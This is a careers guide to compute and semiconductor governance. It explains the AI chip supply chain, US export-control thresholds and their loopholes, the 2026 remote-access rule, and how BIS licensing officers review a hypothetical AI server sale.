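# Careers in compute and semiconductor governance

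## The chip supply chain, export controls and the jobs they create

Compute governance is the use of control over AI chips and data centres, or of knowledge about them, to steer how people develop and use artificial intelligence. "Compute" means computing power, most of which comes from AI chips, processors specialised for training and running AI models. Companies install these chips by the thousand in data centres. Governments subsidise chip factories, pay for computing centres that researchers can use, and restrict who may buy the most powerful chips through export controls. These controls create work for people who write the rules, decide which sales to permit, catch smugglers, advise companies and study whether the controls work.

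These jobs draw on knowledge of both chip design and regulation, which people rarely have together. For example, an official who sets a limit on chip speed needs to know how a designer could work around it, but most people who know that have never drafted a regulation.

### From design software to remote customer

Engineers design a data-centre GPU (graphics processing unit, the kind of AI chip that Nvidia sells) by describing its circuit in a specialised language. Electronic design automation software then turns the description into a layout of billions of transistors and checks it against the factory's manufacturing rules, of which there are more than 25,000 at the 3-nanometre generation. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA hold over 85% of the market for this software, according to Kundojjala, Patel and Wong (2026), in *EDA Market Primer*. Restricting access to the software is a weak way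 for a government to stop a rival's chip industry. Lin, in *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, pointed out that design tools are easier to transfer and use than physical equipment, and that China and several other countries already design their own logic chips (the kind that calculate).

Most chip designers own no factory. The leading designers of AI chips are the American companies Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. Nvidia and AMD sell to other companies, while Google and Amazon design mainly for their own data centres. All four are subject to US law, so the US government can restrict what Nvidia sells without first asking another government. According to Kundojjala and colleagues, a design takes 12 to 24 months to go from code to silicon, so a new limit can block sales of a product that engineers have already spent a year on.

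The finished design goes to a fab, a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers, and the fab depends on machines from a handful of suppliers. Lithography machines print the circuit pattern with light. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest patterns (TechInsights, *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025*), and TrendForce (2025) put ASML's share of the whole lithography market at about 94% in 2024. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan make many of the machines that add thin films of material to the wafer or carve the pattern into those films.

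Some of the supply chain's narrowest points are little known outside the industry. According to Lin's figures from around 2021, two Japanese companies supplied 96% of the tools that coat wafers with light-sensitive material, and Japan and the United States together supplied 93% of advanced photomasks, the stencils for the circuit pattern. If the United States restricts equipment exports alone, it therefore leaves gaps that only Japan and the Netherlands can close. Both countries have restricted exports of EUV machines and of some older lithography machines.

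The research nonprofit Epoch AI estimates that TSMC, in Taiwan, accounts for about 90% of the world's advanced chip fabrication. TSMC makes the logic die, the piece of silicon that does the calculating, roughly 16 weeks before the finished chip ships.

The die needs very fast memory beside it. This high-bandwidth memory, made of stacked memory chips, comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. TSMC then does most of the packaging, mounting the die and the memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon took between 80% and a little over 90% of the world's capacity for this packaging in 2025, according to two Epoch AI estimates. Export controls can have a large effect even at a step that gets little attention, such as memory. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that Samsung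 shipped seven million memory stacks, worth about $1.4 billion, to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone. New US controls then effectively closed that market.

Server makers such as Dell and Supermicro in the United States and Foxconn in Taiwan build the packaged chips into computers, often eight to a machine. There are more suppliers at this stage and resale is easier, so chips are harder to track from this point on. US rules therefore cover both advanced chips and the computers that contain them.

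The servers go into data centres, and a few large cloud companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, own much of the capacity. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips in buildings that can draw more than 100 megawatts. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that only about 140 data centres of that size existed in 2023. Most users of AI chips rent time on them, and the chips may be on another continent. For years this left a gap in the export controls, because a company that could not lawfully import a chip could still rent one abroad.

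### Why compute attracts governance

AI development also needs data, algorithms and skilled people, and governments could in principle regulate any of these. Sastry and colleagues argue for regulating chips by comparing them with these other inputs. Data and algorithms are information, which anyone can easily copy once it is published. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. People's skills are hard to measure, since citation counts are a poor guide to who will build the next model, and civil liberties rightly limit what a government can do to people.

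A chip is a physical object, so one user's work on it takes capacity from others, and whoever holds it can cut off everyone else's access, by unplugging it if necessary. Inspectors can count chips and look up the speed of each chip model. The electricity and cooling that a large cluster needs make it hard to hide. So few companies handle the critical steps in the supply chain that a government can affect world supply by regulating one or two of them.

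The same paper acknowledges weak points in governing AI through chips. A trained model is a file that a thief can copy, so controlling chips works much better on the development of AI than on its later use. Some specialised systems could do serious harm with very little compute, and better algorithms keep lowering the amount of compute that a given result requires.

Controls also give their targets a reason to build their own supply chain. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review predicts that restrictions will constrain China in the short term but leave it less exposed to Western pressure later. Chinese equipment makers have already gained business as foreign suppliers pulled back after the US restrictions, according to TechInsights. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Updated Supply Chain Explorer for Advanced Semiconductors*, a public data tool from Georgetown University's Center for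 Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), shows Chinese gains between 2019 and 2024 in machines for etching, polishing and adding films. Lithography is the exception, and CSET analysts Jacob Feldgoise and Hanna Dohmen call it "the critical chokepoint". So the case for chip controls is strong for now but will probably weaken over time, at a different rate for each type of machine, which creates work for people who can track those rates.

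### What an export control is

An export control is a legal rule that requires government permission, called an export licence, before certain goods, software or know-how go to certain countries, buyers or uses. AI chips fall under the rules for dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. In the United States, these rules are the Export Administration Regulations. They apply to the first sale abroad, to later resale from one foreign country to another, and to transfers between parties inside a foreign country. They also cover many goods that never enter the United States. Under the "foreign direct product" rules, a chip from a Taiwanese fab can come under US law because American technology or software went into making it. This is a large part of why the American links in the supply chain matter so much.

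If a distributor in California receives an order for two thousand data-centre GPUs from a company in Malaysia, its compliance staff must look up three things.

- **The item.** The regulations list controlled products by their technical characteristics, and each entry has a code; advanced AI chips fall mainly under 3A090. The staff match the GPU to an entry and then check the destination, since the same chip may need a licence for one country and none for another. Malaysia has needed one since November 2026, with an exception for many US-owned buyers, because US officials see a high risk of diversion there, meaning that goods move on to a forbidden buyer or country.
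- **The buyer.** The Entity List names foreign organisations to which controlled exports need a licence, which the government often refuses. A company on the list stays on it wherever the goods are going.
- **The use.** Even an unlisted buyer in an unrestricted country can trigger a licence requirement if the seller has "knowledge" of a prohibited use, such as certain military work or, now, renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

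The three kinds of control require people with different skills. Item controls need engineers, because they depend on where the technical threshold is set. Buyer controls need investigators who can trace the ownership of newly registered companies. Use controls shift much of the work to private companies, since sellers have to ask about their customers' customers and record the answers.

### Who holds which power in the United States

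The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the dual-use rules. *Export Controls* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, describes how BIS divides the work. The Export Administration unit drafts regulations, decides licence applications and negotiates with other governments over common controls. Export Enforcement employs special agents with police powers to investigate suspected violations, and runs end-use checks to confirm that foreign buyers are genuine and use the goods as declared.

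The Departments of Defense, Energy and State review licence applications alongside BIS, and each makes its own recommendation. If they disagree, the case moves up to more senior officials. BIS also runs a joint process among agencies for adding names to the Entity List. Congress passed the underlying law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and sets the bureau's budget. It can also demand an account of how the system is working, as when Senator Charles Schumer requested the GAO report.

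Actual power can sit outside this formal division. According to the bureau's November press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the president's security staff, the National Security Council, both directed the work on the remote-access rule and wrote it. That is a strange thing for an agency to put in its own press release, and Treasury has no regular part in the licence reviews that GAO describes. One rule is thin evidence for a general shift, but it matters to anyone who wants to influence chip policy from inside government, because the drafting may happen outside BIS. BIS staff still have to administer the rule, and the published text directs technical questions to the head of the bureau's AI, Computers, and Telecommunications Division.

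### The rules as of December 2026

The present controls began on October 7, 2022, when BIS restricted exports of advanced chips, of computers that contain them and of some chipmaking equipment, along with certain work by Americans for foreign chipmakers. The bureau has tightened them since, "albeit in fits and starts", in the words of the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration added checks that fabs and packaging companies must make on their customers. It also issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, with countries in tiers, and controlled the files of some AI models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and for eighteen months companies could not be sure which parts of it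 still counted. In January 2026 BIS changed how it reviews licence applications for advanced chips. Then Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule and began to require licences for chips in data centres anywhere that supply significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The public can comment until January 19, 2027. (Readers of the text will find "Super Intelligence" or "SI" wherever they expect "AI", because a presidential order changed the government's vocabulary.)

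### Who employs people for this work

A new rule creates work for all of these employers at once. Morrison Foerster sent its clients a long analysis of the remote-access rule on the day it took effect, and advised data-centre operators, cloud companies, chip designers, fabs and packagers to review their customer checks and contracts. *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (Kurland, 2026), an assessment for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, had come out the day before. The engineers and analysts who evaluate applications at BIS will have a new category to handle.

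Research is the most common role for people who know AI hardware, according to *AI hardware*, a guide by 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity that approaches the subject out of concern about catastrophic risk. The guide names CSET, CSIS, RAND and the Center for a New American Security among the think tanks that employ people with this knowledge. Most think tanks are legally nonprofits, but the table lists them separately from other nonprofits because they write mainly for policymakers, while a group like Epoch AI spends more of its effort on data that anybody can use.

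| Employer | Example | Main task | Typical job title |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export-control office | BIS Export Administration | Drafting rules and assessing licence applications | Licensing officer |
| Enforcement unit | BIS Export Enforcement | Investigating violations and checking foreign buyers | Special agent; export control officer (posted abroad) |
| Company | Chip designer, equipment maker or cloud provider | Classifying products, checking customers and applying for licences | Export compliance manager |
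| Think tank | CSET, CSIS | Analysing the supply chain and proposing or criticising rules | Research analyst |
| Nonprofit | Epoch AI | Estimating how many chips exist, who has them and what limits supply | Researcher |
| Legislature | US Congress | Drafting bills and overseeing the agencies | Committee staff member |

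## Setting the technical limits in a chip rule

Officials who draft a chip rule have to turn an aim, such as keeping China's armed forces from training advanced AI, into a numerical limit. Compliance staff at a distributor decide whether a shipment needs a licence, so they must be able to work out from a data sheet how a chip compares with that limit. Drafting takes about seven steps: state the aim, choose a property of the chip to measure, set a limit, test it against existing chips and easy modifications of them, write the legal text, take comments and revise. The work needs an engineer, a lawyer and a policy analyst, and several mistakes in the US chip rules are the kind that happen when one of the three is missing.

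### Choosing what to measure

The first rule, issued in October 2022, was meant to slow China's military modernisation and surveillance without unduly harming ordinary trade. A policy analyst has to narrow an aim this broad. One commenter told the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that Chinese military systems run mainly on older, simpler chips, which the controls would hardly affect. BIS replied in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which revised the first rule, that supercomputers and the most advanced weapons, such as hypersonic missiles, do depend on advanced chips. Drafters who skip this argument can end up restricting whatever is easiest to measure. The lawyer checks the aim against the Export Control Reform Act, which requires BIS to keep evaluating how its controls affect American technological leadership.

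The engineer then looks for a property that follows the aim closely and that manufacturers already publish. Training an AI model consists mostly of one operation repeated an enormous number of times: multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. Since 2023 the US rules have measured this with total processing performance:

Total processing performance = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak, in trillions of these multiply-and-add operations per second, and bit length is the size of the numbers it multiplies. The factor of 2 reflects the industry's practice of counting the multiplication and the addition separately. Data sheet figures already include it, so in practice the score is the advertised trillions of operations per second times the bit length. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counts.

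Nvidia's H100, its leading data-centre GPU when BIS wrote the 2023 rule, performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying 989 by the bit length gives a total processing performance of about 15,800. The chip is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so the result is about the same. Including the bit length lets officials apply one limit to chips that work at different precisions.

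A lawyer who did this sum alone could easily get double the correct answer by using the 16-bit figure that Nvidia advertises for the H100, about 1,979 trillion operations per second. That figure applies only when the chip can skip some of the zeros in its data, a technique called sparsity. BIS counts only "dense" calculations, which don't skip zeros.

Engineers tend to leave a term undefined when everyone in their field seems to know it. The 2022 rule used "TOPS" (trillions of operations per second) without defining an operation, and a commenter pointed out that the industry has no consistent definition. BIS agreed, and it wrote the current formula with its Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee, which gives the bureau access to industry experts.

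### The 2022 limits and the A800

The October 2022 rule covered a chip only if it scored at least 4,800 on a forerunner of total processing performance and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for training AI, scored 4,992 and exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. The limit on data exchange made some technical sense, because developers train a large model on thousands of chips that constantly pass results to each other.

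But a designer could escape the rule by lowering either figure, and lowering the data rate did less harm to the chip. By November 2022 Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its data rate cut to 400 gigabytes per second. The H800, an H100 with its rate cut from 900 to 400, followed in 2023. Both chips were legal and kept their full calculating speed for AI work. Slower links hinder training, but software engineers can partly work around them by having the chips communicate less. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

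An engineer who tests a draft limit has to work out, as a competitor's product manager would, which feature the company could reduce and how much the customer would lose. The lawyer can spot the same weakness in the wording, since a chip escapes two limits joined by "and" if it falls below either of them. The analyst can explain why a company would redesign a chip to do this. China was a large market for Nvidia, so it was worth having engineers design a legal version.

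### The 2023 limits and the H20

A year later BIS conceded the point. It had learned that chips below the 2022 limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability", in the words of the Bureau of Industry and Security. The bureau dropped the limit on data rate and kept the one on performance, as the National Law Review reported. It also added a second measure, performance density:

Performance density = total processing performance ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

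The law firm Baker McKenzie explained the density limit added in 2023 as a defence against buyers who combine many smaller chips to match one restricted chip. Suppose Nvidia made the H100 as four equal chips and sold them separately. Each would have a total processing performance of about 3,950, below the 4,800 threshold, and a buyer could wire four of them together. But the H100's die measures 814 square millimetres, so the density is about 19 for both the whole chip and each quarter. The 2023 rule covers any data-centre chip with a density of 5.92 or more once its total processing performance reaches 1,600. Nvidia would have to divide the H100 into ten to get each chip below 1,600, and connecting ten chips costs much more and uses much more power than using one.

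The "applicable" area includes only silicon with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind that fabs use for advanced chips. Without that word, a designer could lower the calculated density by attaching a large piece of cheap, older silicon. Preventing this takes an engineer to anticipate the workaround and a lawyer to write wording that excludes it.

BIS arranged the limits in two tiers. A chip belongs to a tier if it meets either of that tier's conditions.

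| Tier | Total processing performance | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Upper (3A090.a) | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Upper (3A090.a) | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower (3A090.b) | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| Lower (3A090.b) | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

Sellers needed a licence to export upper-tier data-centre chips to China and a range of other countries. For the lower tier, BIS created a licence exception that let sellers ship to China if they notified the bureau and it did not object within 25 days. Chips neither designed nor marketed for data centres, such as those in gaming computers, were outside the entry if they scored below 4,800.

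Nvidia then designed the H20 for the Chinese market. It performs about 148 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a total processing performance of about 2,370. Its die is the same 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 2.9. Both figures are far below the upper tier. The H20 also misses the lower tier, because it meets only one of the two thresholds in each condition. Its performance is just over 1% below the 2,400 required by the first, and its density is about 9% below the 3.2 required by the second. It therefore needed neither a licence nor a notification under these limits, though the same performance on a die of 740 square millimetres would have put it in the lower tier.

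| Nvidia chip | Total processing performance | Performance density | Chip-to-chip data rate (GB/s) | Over the 2022 limits? | Over the 2023 limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 19 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 19 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | About 2,370 | 2.9 | 900 | No | No |
| H200 | About 15,800 | 19 | 900 | Yes | Yes |

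The H20 has only about 15% of the H100's calculating speed, but it has the same chip-to-chip data rate and faster memory. This suits it to running finished AI models, where a chip often spends more time waiting for data from memory than calculating. The 2023 limits focused on training. As developers began to spend more of their computing power on running models, the H20 became more useful, despite being weak by the official measure. Policy analysts are responsible for tracking such shifts.

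In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it would need a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip that matched the H20's memory speed or data rate. By August the government had changed course and begun to grant licences, and Nvidia had agreed to give it 15% of the revenue from those sales.

### The H200 and today's limits

The 2023 thresholds of 4,800 and 1,600 were still in place in April 2025, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025). By then, BIS had also added a paragraph, 3A090.c, for high-bandwidth memory. Later changes have mostly concerned what happens to chips over the limit.

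The largest of these changes came in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect in January. Officials now judge licence applications for China case by case, instead of starting from a presumption of denial, if the chip has a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip exchanges data with its memory) below 6,500 gigabytes per second. This covers the H200, an H100 with more and faster memory, which still needs a licence because its total processing performance is more than three times the 4,800 threshold.

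BIS seems to have based these two ceilings on existing products. It names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples, and the MI325X has a total processing performance of about 20,900 and a memory bandwidth of 6,000. Nvidia's newer B200, at about 36,000, is well above the performance ceiling. Basing limits on known chips makes the result predictable, but the limits are then a poor guide to what level of computing power is dangerous.

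BIS also drew on its experience with modified chips. The 2023 formula relies on the manufacturer's advertised performance. Under the 2026 policy, an independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment, and the exporter must explain any change in the chip's specifications since launch. The policy also limits a company's shipments of a product to China and Macau to half the number of units it has shipped to customers in the United States.

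### Drafting, comments and corrections

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually publishes urgent controls as interim final rules, which take effect before the public comments on them. Companies complained in 2022 that this left no time to prepare. BIS answered that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and parts. That is a fair reason, but taking comments late means that some errors are found only after the rule is in force.

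BIS received 43 relevant comments on the October 2022 rule, covering 78 topics, and many pointed to gaps between the wording and the technology. One company asked whether a network router could fall under the entry, since the text included "bit-manipulation" and routers do a lot of it. BIS said it had never meant to cover telecommunications equipment. The first rule had also covered anything elsewhere on the control list that matched the new limits. Exporters found this nearly impossible to apply, because they would have had to check every product against a chip formula. In 2023 BIS replaced that provision with additions to nine named entries.

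The exchange over chips from foreign fabs shows how the three roles fit together. A fab often cannot calculate the total processing performance of a customer's design, yet it may need a US licence to export the finished chip. BIS therefore chose signs that a fab can check for itself, namely more than 50 billion transistors combined with high-bandwidth memory. The engineer can say that such a chip is very likely over the limit. The lawyer decides what legal weight those signs carry. BIS made them a warning that the fab must resolve, which leaves room for evidence that the chip is below the limit. The analyst judges how much legitimate business the warning will slow down.

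Even careful drafters make mistakes in rules this long. In 2023, BIS told a commenter that it was keeping the limit on chip-to-chip data rate, but the new entry in the same document no longer contained that limit. The following April, the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) corrected errors, including a reference to the wrong paragraph on replacement parts. In February 2025, BIS had to correct the entry for advanced chips four weeks after amending it, in its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). A wrong cross-reference can change which shipments are lawful, and an engineer checking whether the draft makes technical sense would probably miss it.

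A 2022 comment suggests that few people are qualified for this work. The commenter said that only a small group, with expertise in both semiconductors and the export regulations, could fully understand the rule. BIS disagreed, but it simplified the calculation anyway.

### What the remote-access rule had to define

The November 2026 rule required a wider range of knowledge because it covers the use of chips after installation. In 2023, BIS had asked for ideas on questions including how a cloud company could tell that a customer was developing a powerful AI model, and whether to set thresholds by model size or the amount of training data. The final rule uses a hardware measure, which a data-centre operator can check without examining its customers' work.

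The drafters also had to work around BIS's own advice, given in 2009 and repeated in 2014, that its regulations did not cover providing computing power over a network, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The House of Representatives had voted 369–22 in January 2026 for a bill to bring remote access under the export-control law itself. The drafters instead attached the licence requirement to the chips. A seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or the other restricted countries. An operator that starts to serve such customers later also needs one. Morrison Foerster nevertheless called some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier deployments "contestable", so lawyers probably have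 much more work to do on this point.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, summed over all the chips involved. That is about 760 H100s, well under half the number of H800s that DeepSeek used for V3. An operator could avoid a limit on single buildings by spreading a customer's work over several, so the rule also adds together "linked data centers", which share resources and balance work among themselves over a network. Somebody who knows chips but has never run a data centre might not think of this, or might define a link so broadly that every site with an internet connection counts. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers. The same chips can switch between running a recommender and training a language model, so the exemption is only useful if someone can tell which they are doing.

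Corporate lawyers have to work out what the word "headquartered" should cover. A Chinese group can own a company in Singapore through two holding companies elsewhere, and a seller can't tell this from the Singaporean company's name and address. The drafters therefore also considered where the ultimate parent company is headquartered, and sellers must examine direct and indirect ownership when checking customers. BIS had doubts about this test in 2023, when it asked the public how to define it and whether exporters could get the information they would need.

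Choosing the countries calls for an analyst who follows trade flows. The new licence requirement covers Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. The exemption for US-owned buyers depends on monthly reports. If the analyst picks the wrong countries, honest buyers there wait for licences while smugglers move to neighbouring countries. Because smugglers can move, the Commerce Secretary has the power to add countries.

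Treasury's part in writing the rule may matter here, because the engineers who assess chips for export work at BIS, while Treasury's long experience is in tracing ownership to enforce financial sanctions. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, Stan (2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." How much BIS's engineers contributed is not public.

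### Whether a fixed limit can last

A common objection to all these numbers is that fixed limits become outdated as chips improve. The first sign tends to be that ordinary products exceed the limit. Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) records that in October 2022 BIS also created a lightly controlled category for chips that perform eight trillion operations per second or more. The processors in leading smartphones already exceeded that figure, and a year later BIS made the category eligible for an existing exception for consumer devices. BIS has also asked whether its definition of a supercomputer will come to include ordinary commercial data centres. The remote-access threshold of 12 million will become outdated in the same way, since reaching it takes 760 H100s but only about 330 of the newer B200s.

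BIS replies that it reviews its limits regularly and changes them when necessary. A better defence is that a fixed number gives exporters certainty, which a vaguer standard such as "the most advanced chips" would not. Whether it is a fault for a limit to become outdated depends on the policy's aim. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said in 2022 that it was no longer enough to stay "a couple of generations ahead" of rivals and that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible. A fixed limit suits that aim because the gap between what China may buy and what American companies use grows every year without any new rule. A government that wants to let China buy chips slightly behind the best has to keep raising the number, and the January 2026 policy on the H200 looks like a step in that direction.

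In 2023 BIS asked engineers for another approach, in which chips would work at full speed in groups of up to, for example, 256, but could exchange almost no data with anything outside the group. A buyer could then train small models but not the largest. The limit would apply to the cluster instead of the chip, but someone would still have to revisit the number, because a group of 256 chips also gets faster with every generation.

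The objection is strongest on speed. Nvidia was selling the A800 within weeks of the 2022 rule, and BIS took a year to respond. Better drafting might have prevented that loophole, but new chips will keep arriving faster than new rules unless the bureau has permanent engineers who test the limits between one rule and the next.

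## Deciding an export licence

When a chip is over the limit, a licensing officer at the Bureau of Industry and Security, often an engineer, assesses the application for a particular sale and proposes whether to allow it. *Part 750* of the bureau's export regulations sets out the steps and deadlines for licence applications.

Suppose that in December 2026 a distributor in California applies to send 250 servers, each with eight Nvidia H200s, to a cloud company in Malaysia. The buyer is two years old and will rent out the 2,000 chips from a new data centre. Its largest customer will be a video-app company in Singapore, which wants to rent 600 of the chips. The rules and deadlines in this hypothetical case are real.

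### The first nine days

The legal time limit starts when BIS registers the application in its electronic system. Within nine days, the officer has to check the product's classification, confirm that the sale needs a licence, ask for anything missing, and either propose a decision or refer the case to other agencies. Applications for AI servers must include a purchase order or similar contract, according to the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile, a customs-information site. The order can be conditional on the licence, and it gives the officer a named buyer and a quantity to compare with the application.

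Classification takes engineering judgement. The H200 falls under 3A090.a, and a computer built around it normally falls under 4A090. But a server that also encrypts data can fall under 5A002.z or 5A992.z instead. The officer has to read the server's specifications as well as the code the exporter chose, because a licence covers only the items the application describes.

The law determines whether the sale needs a licence. Under the November rule, sales to Malaysia need one unless the buyer is US-owned. If the buyer were an American cloud company's Malaysian subsidiary, the officer would return the application, noting that no licence was needed. This buyer is Malaysian-owned, so the officer continues the review.

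### Examining the buyer and the use

BIS has to consider the reliability of every party to the sale, along with any available intelligence. This part depends more on knowledge of companies. A two-year-old cloud company that orders 2,000 H200s may be a real start-up or a front for a forbidden buyer, so the officer looks at who owns it, who runs it and how it can afford the chips. Engineering knowledge also helps the officer check whether the company's data centre could run them. An eight-chip H200 server draws roughly 10 kilowatts, so the 250 servers in this order would need about 2.5 megawatts before cooling, and a lease on a one-megawatt hall would be a warning sign.

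The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can arrange a visit to the buyer before it decides, but it rarely does. It completed 54 of these pre-licence checks in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*, and processed about 30,500 applications in calendar year 2025. Officers therefore decide nearly all cases from documents and intelligence.

The Singapore customer is harder to assess. The officer traces its ownership through a holding company to a parent in Shenzhen, which takes somebody who can read Chinese company records. Because of that parent, the remote-access threshold of 12 million units of total processing performance applies. Six hundred H200s, at about 15,800 units each, come to about 9.5 million. But the customer already rents 300 H100s at the buyer's older site, which bring the total to about 14.2 million, above the threshold.

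The two sites count together only if they are "linked data centers", and an engineer has to read the network plans to tell.

The customer also says it wants the chips for recommending videos, which would make it exempt. The officer can check the order for clues, such as fast links among all 250 servers, which would suit training a large language model. But large recommender systems can also use such links, so the officer would still be relying partly on the customer's word.

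### Referral to Defense, Energy and State

The officer refers the application to the three departments at the same time, and each has 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions or denial. Defense is mainly concerned with national security and regional stability, and Energy with nuclear proliferation. State has a longer list of concerns, including missile technology, terrorism and sanctions. A department that recommends denial must give its reasons and cite both the statute and the regulation behind them, so an engineer at Defense with a well-founded concern may still need a lawyer's help to object. A department that misses the deadline counts as having no objection.

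Reviewers often have less information than BIS. GAO interviewed officials at all four departments for its June 2025 audit and found that the relevant documents were in several places. BIS processes applications in an unclassified system and sends them to the other departments through a classified one. It keeps its background reports on foreign companies on a separate classified website, which only a limited number of reviewers can open. Energy officials told GAO that they did not always know when a report existed.

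Officials also told GAO that they had sometimes recommended denial just to start the dispute procedure, because everyone receives more information during it. This wastes senior people's time on a problem that better software could solve. BIS acknowledged that no single system held everything the reviewers needed, and Commerce agreed to GAO's recommendation to improve access.

In the invented case, a Defense analyst who follows China's armed forces finds that the Shenzhen parent has sold video-analysis software to a military university. Defense recommends denying the licence. State recommends approving it with conditions, and Energy has no objection.

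### Settling the disagreement

Any disagreement goes to the Operating Committee, which has members from Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and non-voting members from the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the CIA. The applicant can present information in person. The chair, whom the Commerce Secretary appoints, then decides alone.

A department that objects can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, which decides by majority vote. Further appeals go to the Export Administration Review Board, where the Secretaries of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy vote, and then to the President. A Senate-confirmed official, or someone acting in such a post, must sign the first appeal, and the head of the department must sign the later ones. Few sales are important enough for a cabinet secretary to sign an appeal, so the chair from Commerce probably makes the final decision in most disputes.

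| Step | Time limit | Latest day | Main knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS checks the application and refers it | 9 days | 9 | Chip engineering, export law, companies |
| Defense, Energy and State make recommendations | 30 days | 39 | Weapons and chip engineering, companies, China |
| Operating Committee chair decides | 14 days | 53 | Export law, weighing technical evidence |
| Appeal to the Advisory Committee, then its vote | 5 + 11 days | 69 | Policy, law |
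| Appeal to the Review Board, then its vote | 5 + 11 days | 85 | Policy, relations with China and allies |
| Appeal to the President | 5 days | 90 | Policy |

These limits add up to 90 days, the longest that BIS may take to resolve an application or refer it to the President. But a case can lawfully take longer, because the clock stops while the applicant answers questions, officials carry out a pre-licence check, or BIS waits for another government's assurances. On its web page *Operating Committee (OC)*, BIS says the chair's decision comes "on average" within 14 days, which is a looser description of the deadline than the regulation gives.

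### Writing the conditions

The chair approves the Malaysian sale with three conditions. The buyer must give the Shenzhen parent and its other subsidiaries no access, must keep the servers at the address in the application, and must rent no more than 700 chips across both sites to Chinese-headquartered customers. Seven hundred chips come to about 11.1 million units, which is below the threshold, and a data-centre manager can count chips without knowing the formula. Setting this limit requires an engineer to choose the number and a lawyer to make the condition enforceable. Defense does not appeal the decision.

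A licence condition should add to what the law already requires. In 2014 BIS introduced a standard statement at the top of every licence so that reviewers would no longer need conditions that only restated the regulations and confused exporters. The departments later disagreed about how to apply this guidance. Defense officials showed GAO seven licences from which they said BIS had removed conditions that the Operating Committee had already agreed to.

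BIS acknowledged removing conditions from five licences. In three, the conditions repeated assurances the exporter had already given, and in two they concerned items or uses that were not part of the sale. Those are reasonable grounds for removing them, but BIS had not consulted Defense, whose officials found out when they looked up the old cases as precedents. A department that agrees to a sale because of a condition has less reason to compromise next time if BIS can later remove the condition without consulting it. Commerce accepted GAO's recommendations to consult the other departments before removing conditions and to agree on written guidance with them.

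If the chair had refused the sale, BIS would have had five days to send the distributor a notice of intent to deny, with its reasons and any changes that might allow approval. The distributor would have had 20 days to respond. A denial becomes final on the 45th day after the notice unless BIS changes its mind, and the applicant then has 45 days to appeal. Even an approved licence is void from the day of issue if the application contained a false or misleading statement.

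### Applications per position

The same audit is the best public account of this workload. Between February 2024 and June 2025, GAO analysed BIS's funding, staffing and workload figures going back to fiscal year 2013, checked them against budget documents and asked officials how they planned their staffing. BIS processed 24,782 applications in 2013 and 37,943 in 2023, an increase of 53%. Its Export Administration unit had 217 positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024.

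2013: 24,782 ÷ 217 ≈ 114 applications per position

2023: 37,943 ÷ 218 ≈ 174 applications per position

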